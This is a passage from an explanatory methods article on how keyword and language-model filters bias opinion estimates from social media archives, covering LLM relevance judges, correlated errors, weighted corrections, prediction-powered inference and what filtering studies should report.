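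The researchers then read all nine passages labeled as harm in the whole collection, which came from seven reports. Five of the passages, from four reports, described real incidents. The paper's abstract gives the number of reports disclosing harm as seven, which includes the three with only false positives. If these five passages were the only cases among the 24,189, a random sample of 474 would include one less than 10% of the time. Reading the labeled passages corrected the false positives but could not reveal incidents the model had missed.

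The two counts of harm labels are also hard to reconcile. If the model had wrongly labeled passages at the same rate in the full run as in the check, it would have produced about 2,000 harm labels rather than nine. The researchers may have changed the prompt or the model between the two, in which case the published precision and recall describe an earlier version of the filter.

One person labeled the 474 passages, and the researchers reviewed those labels wherever they differed from the model's. This review corrects the person's slips, but when the person and the model make the same mistake, the model's label is counted as correct.

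### Language models as relevance judges

A language model that filters posts does much the same job as a TREC assessor, and search researchers disagree about whether it can replace one. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) argues that it can. The study compared relevance grades from NIST's assessors with grades from UMBRELA, a tool that prompts a language model. The two sets of grades put 75 search systems in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Involving people in the model's judgments did not noticeably increase the correlation.

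Later work at TREC supports the result. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur et al., 2026) compared combined judgments from several models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with human judgments on 22 topics. Both sets of judgments produced the same top ten of 46 systems and the same top two. But they ordered 11 of the 45 pairs within the top ten differently, though some of those pairs had nearly identical scores. Agreement was also weaker on individual topics than on averages over all of them.

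In some evaluations, language models have already replaced human assessors. According to *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models track* (2026), the organizers planned to have NIST assessors label the language models' answers but instead had GPT-5 compare the answers with NIST's reference answers.

The main objection is circularity, which arises when a model judges systems built on similar models. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reanalyzed the UMBRELA results and found that the correlation fell to 0.51 among the 20 best systems. Clarke's team had entered a system designed to exploit automatic judging by ranking a pool of documents according to a language model's judgments. It came fifth under UMBRELA and 28th under the human assessors.

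Clarke and Dietz also simulated every system using UMBRELA to reorder its results before UMBRELA scored them. Twelve systems then scored above 0.95 out of 1, although the same systems scored only 0.68 to 0.72 under human judgment. UMBRELA tended to rank the top five systems in the reverse of their order under human judgment, with a correlation of −0.40. The reordering also improved the systems' scores under human judgment, so UMBRELA's labels were useful for finding relevant documents even though they were misleading as a test.

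Balog, Metzler and Qin reported in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) that model judges clearly favored rankings produced by language models. According to *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026), the same study found no systematic bias against AI-written text. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) found that programs built to reorder search results outperformed UMBRELA as judges in 40–50% of cases. This supports Clarke and Dietz's view that ranking and judging are essentially the same task, so a judge gives little independent evidence about a ranker of the same kind.

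The low correlation among the top systems is weaker evidence than the simulation. It was measured on only 27 human-judged topics, and systems with similar scores easily change rank. Clarke and Dietz didn't compare UMBRELA with a second human assessor, and human assessors also disagree about the order of systems.

Filtering depends more on whether models judge individual texts correctly. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (Fernandes and Pereira, 2026) tested Jev, a model that returns structured decisions instead of text, and concluded that it ranked search systems in essentially the same order as human experts did. The table uses the paper's counts to show how Jev would perform as a filter, with partially relevant documents treated as relevant.

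| | Audit court rules | Legislative proposals |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pairs of query and document | 812 | 8,205 |
| Relevant, according to experts | 37% | 51% |
| Relevant, according to Jev | 61% | 54% |
| Jev's precision | 54% | 76% |
| Jev's recall | 89% | 81% |
| Rank correlation, first 10 results | 0.92 | 0.93 |

Jev ranked systems about equally well on both collections, but almost half of the documents it would have kept from the court rules were irrelevant. An opinion dataset filtered this way could be badly biased. *NormasTCU* (2026), an earlier study of the court rules, likewise found that language models tended to overuse the label "relevant". It found the models adequate for comparing systems on measures that reward ranking relevant documents near the top, but not on precision or recall in the first ten results.

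Language models can be stricter or more lenient than human assessors. In *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023), a model labelled 44% of 3,000 query-document pairs not relevant, compared with 33% for TREC assessors. With that prompt, it was right 94% of the time when it labelled a pair relevant but only 68% of the time when it labelled one not relevant. The first pass of the Llama filter was also too strict, while UMBRELA was more lenient than the human assessors. Researchers therefore have to check their particular model and prompt on the posts they are filtering. Current models are better than many of those tested and will probably make fewer errors, but with a vague criterion, what counts as a passing mention would still depend on the model.

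Using one language model to check another's filtering of an opinion dataset can be circular. If both treat passing mentions of AI as relevant, the measured precision will be high even if human readers would call those mentions irrelevant. Using a model from another company may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are more accurate or come from the same developer.

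### One model for filtering and sentiment

When one model both filters posts and labels the opinions in them, its filtering errors and labeling errors may be related. Suppose 400 of 1,000 posts about AI are negative, and 100 of those 400 are sarcastic. The model labels the sarcastic posts positive and all the others correctly, and its filter drops 200 of the 1,000 posts.

If the filter drops posts at random, 800 remain, including 80 sarcastic ones. The study then reports that 30% of posts are negative, when the correct share is 40%. Checking the labels would show that 10% were wrong, and correcting them would bring the result back to 40%.

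If the filter instead drops all 100 sarcastic posts because the model doesn't recognize them as opinions about AI, along with 100 others at random, the study reports 33%. This is closer to the truth, but a check of the kept posts would find every label correct and miss the remaining error of 7 points, because the filter has removed the posts that would have exposed the model's weakness.

The Weibo study is open to this problem because one language model, DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-flash, both made the final decision about relevance and labeled each post's stance. Lai and colleagues measured its accuracy separately on topics (88%) and stance (80%), but these figures don't show whether it would also have misread the stance of the posts it wrongly excluded.

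Yüce and colleagues largely avoided the problem for sentiment by scoring it with a different and much smaller model. But they used Llama both to filter the records and to infer whether teachers or students wrote them. Llama's kappa with two human coders on the writers' roles was 0.38 and 0.43, compared with 0.60 between the coders. If Llama misunderstood the same kinds of post in both tasks, the comparison between teachers and students could be distorted.

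None of these studies directly tested whether the two kinds of error are related, and the evidence from other work is indirect. In *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025), language models that graded essays agreed with one another more than with human graders. This suggests that changing models may not make errors independent. But like the research on correlated errors, the study compares different models on the same task, so it doesn't measure how one model's errors on two tasks are related.

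Researchers could find out whether the filter's errors are related to the sentiment model's errors by having people code a sample of posts, including some the filter rejected, for both relevance and opinion, and then running the sentiment model on the whole sample. If the model is wrong more often on relevant posts the filter rejected than on relevant posts it kept, the errors are related, and accuracy measured only on the kept posts overstates the model's accuracy on all relevant posts.

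## Correcting an estimate and reporting the filter

Researchers can correct a biased percentage without building a better filter. They have coders read a random sample of the kept posts and another of the discarded posts, then weight each sample by the size of the group it came from. In the running example, where 40% of posts about AI are negative but the study reports 26%, coders might read 500 of the kept posts and 5,000 of the discarded ones.

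| | Kept pile | Discard pile |
|---|---:|---:|
| Posts in the pile | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Posts the coders read | 500 | 5,000 |
| Relevant posts among those | 400 | 10 |
| Negative posts among the relevant ones | 120 | 8 |
| Posts that each one read represents | 20 | 198 |
| Estimated relevant posts in the pile | 8,000 | 1,980 |
| Estimated negative posts about AI in the pile | 2,400 | 1,584 |

corrected share = (2,400 + 1,584) / (8,000 + 1,980) = 39.9%

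A researcher who had only the kept sample could remove the false positives, which would raise the reported share from 26% to 30% (120 out of 400). The other 10 points of the correction come from relevant posts that the filter discarded. Pooling the coded posts without weights would give only 31% (128 negative posts out of 410 relevant ones), because missed posts make up 2% of the relevant posts in the samples but 20% of those in the archive.

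### How precise the corrected share is

The result is close to 40% because this sample happens to contain the expected number of missed posts. Everything the researcher knows about missed posts comes from ten of the 5,500 posts. If the sample had contained five relevant posts, four of them negative, the estimate would be 35.5%. If it had contained 15, with 12 negative, the estimate would be 43.5%. A sample would contain five or fewer, or 15 or more, about one time in seven. Coding mistakes on discarded posts also have a large effect. Marking one of the eight negative posts from the discard pile as neutral would lower the estimate by 2 points, while the same mistake on a kept post would lower it by 0.2 points.

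To calculate an interval, the researcher gives every sampled post a score. A relevant post scores 1 minus the estimated share, or about 0.6, if it is negative, and about −0.4 if it is not. An irrelevant post scores 0. The estimate is less certain when scores vary more within a sample and when each sampled post represents more posts in its pile. Here the standard error is about 4 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 32% to 48%. The discard sample accounts for roughly four fifths of the variance.

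This interval excludes both 26% and 30%, so the correction is worth making even with ten missed posts. But the interval is as wide as one from a simple random sample of 150 relevant posts, which is too wide to show whether opinion had moved by 5 points between two years.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, use the same kind of interval at Pinterest, where they estimate the daily share of views that go to content that breaks the rules. They also recalculate the estimate on many random resamples of the day's items, which gives a more reliable interval when a few items carry large weights. If the estimate jumps, they send the items that influenced it most to experts for a second judgment. A researcher could do the same with the ten missed posts.

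Pinterest's method also finds more of the rare items. A model gives each item a risk score, and items with higher scores are more likely to enter the sample. A small constant added to each score gives every item some chance of being chosen. The researchers then weight each item by the inverse of its chance of selection. The model influences which items they check but not how they label them.

In the earlier example, a language model picked out 20,000 discarded posts that included 1,500 of the 2,000 missed ones. If coders read 500 of these and 4,500 of the other 970,000, they would find about 40 missed posts instead of ten, and the interval would shrink from about ±8 points to about ±6. The estimate would still depend heavily on the roughly two missed posts found among the 970,000, because each would represent 216 posts. Relying too much on the model makes this worse. In simulations by Dobi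 and colleagues, moderate reliance on the risk score worked well, but results got much worse with heavier reliance.

### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

The weighted correction uses the opinions in only 410 relevant posts and ignores the sentiment model's labels for the thousands of others. Several statistical methods use both kinds of label. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate a model's average error from a hand-labeled sample and subtract it from the model's result:

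corrected share = model's share in all posts − (model's share in the sample − coders' share in the sample)

For example, suppose a model labels 30% of 10,000 posts negative. In a random sample of 500 more posts from the same source, the model labels 28% negative and coders label 35% negative. The corrected share is 30 − (28 − 35) = 37%. If the model and the coders disagree on 15% of the sample, the 95% interval is about ±3.5 points, compared with ±4.2 for the coders' labels alone. If they disagree on 35%, the interval widens to ±5.2, so using the model's labels makes the estimate less precise than using the coders' labels alone. *PPI++* (2023), the successor to *Prediction-Powered Inference*, addresses this problem by using the data to choose how much weight to give the model.

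Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, propose a related method called design-based supervised learning. It corrects the value for each hand-labeled text:

corrected value = prediction + (human label − prediction) / chance of hand-labeling

Texts without a human label keep their prediction. Suppose 100 posts are all negative, coded as 1, but the model predicts 0.3 for each. Coders label one post chosen at random, so its corrected value is 0.3 + 0.7 / 0.01 = 70.3. The other 99 keep 0.3, so the 100 values average exactly 1. The value 70.3 means nothing for a single post, but averages and regressions based on such values are right on average, even if the model's predictions are poor.

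Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets. In one, a language model identified misinformation with 78% accuracy, and its estimate of the share of misinformation was off by 9 points. The usual 95% confidence interval contained the true share in only 0.6% of trials. With 100 hand-labeled texts, the corrected estimate had almost no bias, and its interval contained the true share in 96% of trials. But the 100 human labels alone also removed the bias, and adding the machine labels only reduced the typical error from 5.0 points to 4.3. On a dataset of toxic comments, where the model was 57% accurate, the typical error fell only from 5.0 points to 4.9, so the machine labels add little precision when the model is inaccurate.

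TeBlunthuis, Valerie Hase and Chung-hong Chan developed a third method, maximum likelihood adjustment. The researcher uses the hand-labeled texts to model the classifier's errors, such as labeling teachers' posts negative too often. For a text without a human label, the calculation includes both possibilities, that it is negative and that it isn't, each weighted by its probability given the classifier's label. The error model must be correct. If it leaves out something that affects the errors, the result can be biased again. Design-based supervised learning doesn't need an error model, only the chance that each text had of being hand-labeled.

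TeBlunthuis and colleagues compared their method with three other corrections in four simulated scenarios, using classifiers that were 72–74% accurate. Only their method gave consistent estimates in all four. Without correction, the estimated effect in one scenario was in the wrong direction. In real data from news site comments, a widely used toxicity classifier was 92% accurate but too often labeled comments toxic when writers disclosed their race or ethnicity. Using its labels, they found that comments with more likes were slightly less toxic, but this relationship did not appear with human labels.

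Later tests have been more mixed. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared prediction-powered inference with design-based supervised learning on four datasets. On average, both were more accurate than the human labels alone, and the design-based method was the most accurate. But on one dataset it was less accurate than the human labels alone at every sample size, and the researchers could not explain why. With fewer than 200 expert labels, the methods became unstable.

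Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of combining human and machine labels to find differences between groups. The statistical corrections reduced false discoveries to the expected rate, but they raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. When no difference existed, analyses using only 100 human labels still found one about 10% of the time. Adding machine labels without a correction raised this to 30–40%. For a study comparing teachers' and students' views of AI, a few hundred careful human labels may therefore be safer than hundreds of thousands of uncorrected machine labels.

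### Why the human sample must include discarded posts

All these methods assume that the hand-labeled sample represents the whole population the researcher wants to describe. The basic version of Angelopoulos and colleagues' method assumes that the labeled and unlabeled texts come from the same distribution. Egami and colleagues require every text to have a known, nonzero chance of being hand-labeled.

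If coders label only kept posts, discarded posts have no chance of being labeled. The methods can still correct the sentiment labels in the kept pile, but the result describes only the relevant posts that the filter kept. In the running example, 30% of those posts are negative, with an interval of about 25% to 35%. Adding machine labels for the rest of the kept pile would narrow the interval around 30%, making the researcher more confident in a figure that is 10 points too low.

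Egami and colleagues point out that researchers can easily meet the condition when they have all the texts from the start, as with a downloaded archive of Reddit forums. They can treat the archive as the population and sample both kept and discarded posts, as in the weighted correction, where each kept post had a 1 in 20 chance of being drawn and each discarded post a 1 in 198 chance. Coders record whether each sampled post is relevant and whether it is both relevant and negative. Researchers then estimate both shares for the whole archive and divide the second by the first.

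### Errors in the human labels

The corrections also treat human labels as correct, which is doubtful for borderline posts. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), agreement between experts fell from 93% to 60% on texts that language models disagreed about. A correction can only bring an estimate closer to what a particular set of coders would have found by reading every post.

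In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) extend the design-based method to samples in which ordinary coders label every text and an expert checks only some of them. The expert's labels correct the coders' labels, which then correct the machine labels. The expert can check more of the texts that coders disagree about but must also check some that they agree about, since two coders can make the same mistake. In simulations and tests on Wikipedia comments, the extended method reduced the typical error by 10–17% compared with using the expert's labels alone. The improvement depends on the coders' labels containing useful information.

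Chew and Williams define a text's true label as the one it would receive under the agreed checking procedure, not as an objective fact. This definition suits a relevance criterion, which depends on the study's purpose.

### Strict and lenient filters

A check that takes less work is to repeat the analysis with a stricter filter and a more lenient one. Suppose the strict filter finds 6,000 relevant posts, 25% of them negative, and the lenient one finds the same posts plus 2,000 more, with 30% negative overall. The 2,000 extra posts must then be 45% negative, so the strict filter misses negative posts more often than others. The share of negative posts may be higher still among those that even the lenient filter misses, but the comparison doesn't show how many of those there are. Coders also have to remove false positives before comparing the two sets, because they are usually more common in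 the lenient one.

Similar results from both filters would be only weak reassurance if the filters started from the same keywords. Changing the keywords is a stronger test. *WordPPR*, a paper on choosing search words, describes an earlier study in which researchers expanded a list of candidates' names to search for tweets about the 2012 US Senate elections. The new dataset was 3.2 times as large and led to different conclusions about sentiment.

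### Bounds when nothing is known about missed posts

Even a researcher who knows nothing about the opinions in missed posts can calculate how much they could matter. At one extreme none of them is negative, and at the other all of them are. If recall is R and a share f of the found posts is negative, the true share lies between:

lowest possible share = R × f

highest possible share = R × f + (1 − R)

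If a filter has 80% recall and 30% of the posts it finds are negative, the true negative share is between 24% and 44%. With 60% recall, it is between 18% and 58%. These bounds are wide, but they may be enough to support a simple conclusion, such as that most posts about AI are not negative. That conclusion holds as long as recall is above about 71%, however critical the missed posts are. At 60% recall, more than 80% of the missed posts would have to be negative to overturn it.

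The bounds are much less useful for trends. If recall is 80% in two years and 30% of found posts are negative in both, the true share could still have risen or fallen by up to 20 points from one year to the other. A researcher can narrow the range by assuming, for instance, that missed posts are at least as negative as found ones. At 80% recall, this puts the true share between 30% and 44%, but the researcher has to defend the assumption.

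### Archives that researchers cannot search

All these bounds require an estimate of recall, and many platforms don't let researchers see the posts that a search missed. For *Garbage in, Garbage Out*, Kim, Huang and Emery (2016) collected about 4 million tweets using broad tobacco terms, then applied a narrower filter that kept 82,205 tweets about e-cigarettes. The filter's precision was above 95%, and a sample of the discarded tweets gave an estimated recall of 86%.

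Kim and colleagues then repeated the calculation as if they had saved only the retrieved tweets and knew roughly how many others there were. They used a Bayesian model, which combines the data with prior assumptions about prevalence, recall and the share of irrelevant tweets that the filter rejects. Estimated recall fell to 75%. When they instead allowed for coders' mistakes in both directions, it rose to 93%. The width of the bounds above is 1 − R, so the same filter on the same tweets could give a width of 7, 14 or 25 points depending on the assumptions.

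Researchers who collect posts as they appear can prepare for this problem. Kim and colleagues recommend broad search terms, such as "smoke", because these also catch posts whose slang the researcher doesn't know. For AI, a researcher could save everything that matches "AI", "bot" or a product name, apply the narrower filter afterwards, and have coders check a sample of what it discards. The resulting recall would cover only posts that the broad terms returned, as does the 86% for e-cigarettes. Studies of X can seldom avoid this limit now, because the platform stopped offering paid access to all public tweets in early 2023, and researchers have since had to rely on outside data providers or on copying pages automatically.

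### What to report

In *Disclosure Standards for Social Media and Generative Artificial Intelligence Research*, Kostygina, Kim and colleagues (2023) propose what every such study should report. The essential items include why the researchers chose the platform, how they got the data, how they built and cleaned the dataset, and who paid for the work. Researchers should also report the filter's precision and recall and how coders checked them, including whether they inspected posts that the filter didn't match. Kim and colleagues had already asked for much of this in 2016. The table applies these items to the running example and adds a corrected result, because TeBlunthuis and colleagues recommend publishing both corrected and uncorrected figures.

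| Item | What the study would report |
|---|---|
| Archive | 1,000,000 posts, with the platform, dates and method of access |
| Relevance criterion | The written rule, with decisions on borderline posts |
| Filter | All keywords and search rules, and any classifier, prompt and threshold |
| Precision | 80% (about 76–83%), from 500 kept posts |
| Recall | 80% (about 69–89%), from 5,000 discarded posts |
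| Agreement between coders | Separate figures for relevance and opinion |
| Negative share | 26% uncorrected, 39.9% corrected (about 32–48%) |

Kostygina and colleagues list the coding manual as optional, which seems too lenient for studies of AI. They require a definition of each category, but a short one may not settle how to treat passing mentions of AI. The share of posts that users or platforms have since deleted and the share that comes from bots are also optional, but both would help anyone trying to repeat a study.

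Many studies report little about their filters. *WordPPR* surveyed all 1,179 articles published in four leading communication journals from 2017 to 2021. Of these, 75 used keywords to collect social media data, and 63 of the 75 (84%) chose the keywords in a single step, without documenting the choice or assessing the results. So at most 12 estimated how many posts their search missed, and probably fewer did, since some may have checked only precision.

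Studies that train a classifier do better at reporting accuracy. TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 of them and found that 85% reported measures such as precision or recall, but only one corrected its results for classifier errors. As with the Weibo classifier, these recall figures usually leave out relevant texts that the search never returned.

Researchers still sometimes check only a filter's precision. Sudhoff, Perumal and colleagues (2026), in *Paid Voices vs. Public Feeds*, used climate keywords to collect more than 113,000 advertisements from Meta and 1.3 million posts from Bluesky. People checked 1,000 of the texts and found that 94.6% were about climate, which is good precision. The description of the dataset includes no estimate of how many relevant texts the keywords missed.

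### Cost and purpose

Most discarded posts are obviously irrelevant, but at 15 seconds each, one coder would still need about 23 hours to read 5,500 of them. That is feasible for many research projects but not for every student paper, and a study with several time periods or groups would need a sample for each. The bounds take almost no work to calculate once there is an estimate of recall, so it makes sense to calculate them first and code a larger discard sample only if the missed posts could change the conclusion.

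Researchers may also save money by automating less. TeBlunthuis and colleagues recommend coding a sample by hand before building a classifier, because the sample may already answer the question. In the running example, the 5,500 hand-coded posts give a corrected share without a sentiment model, and researchers could use the same labels to train one later.

A language model can make it cheaper to review the discarded posts. At Pinterest, model labeling cost less than a tenth as much as human review and was about 15 times faster. But when relevant posts are so rare, many of the model's flags are wrong, so people would have to check the flagged posts, which might be 20 of the 5,000 in the discard sample. They would also need to read a random sample of the unflagged posts to look for relevant ones the model missed.

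Some studies, such as Li and Banks's on what people mean by "AI slop", don't need a corrected percentage. Kostygina and colleagues accept that the right standard depends on the research question. Even so, researchers who only describe themes should publish their search terms, and they can't conclude that nobody holds an opinion just because it is absent from their dataset.

The exemption does not apply when a study ranks its themes by size, because a ranking depends on each theme's share of the texts. Sudhoff and colleagues found that the largest theme on Bluesky, about companies sabotaging climate action, had 5,599 texts, more than the four largest advertising themes combined. They concluded that public discussion there concentrates on criticism of companies and politicians. If their keywords matched a larger share of critics' posts than of other people's, part of that concentration would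 come from the search.
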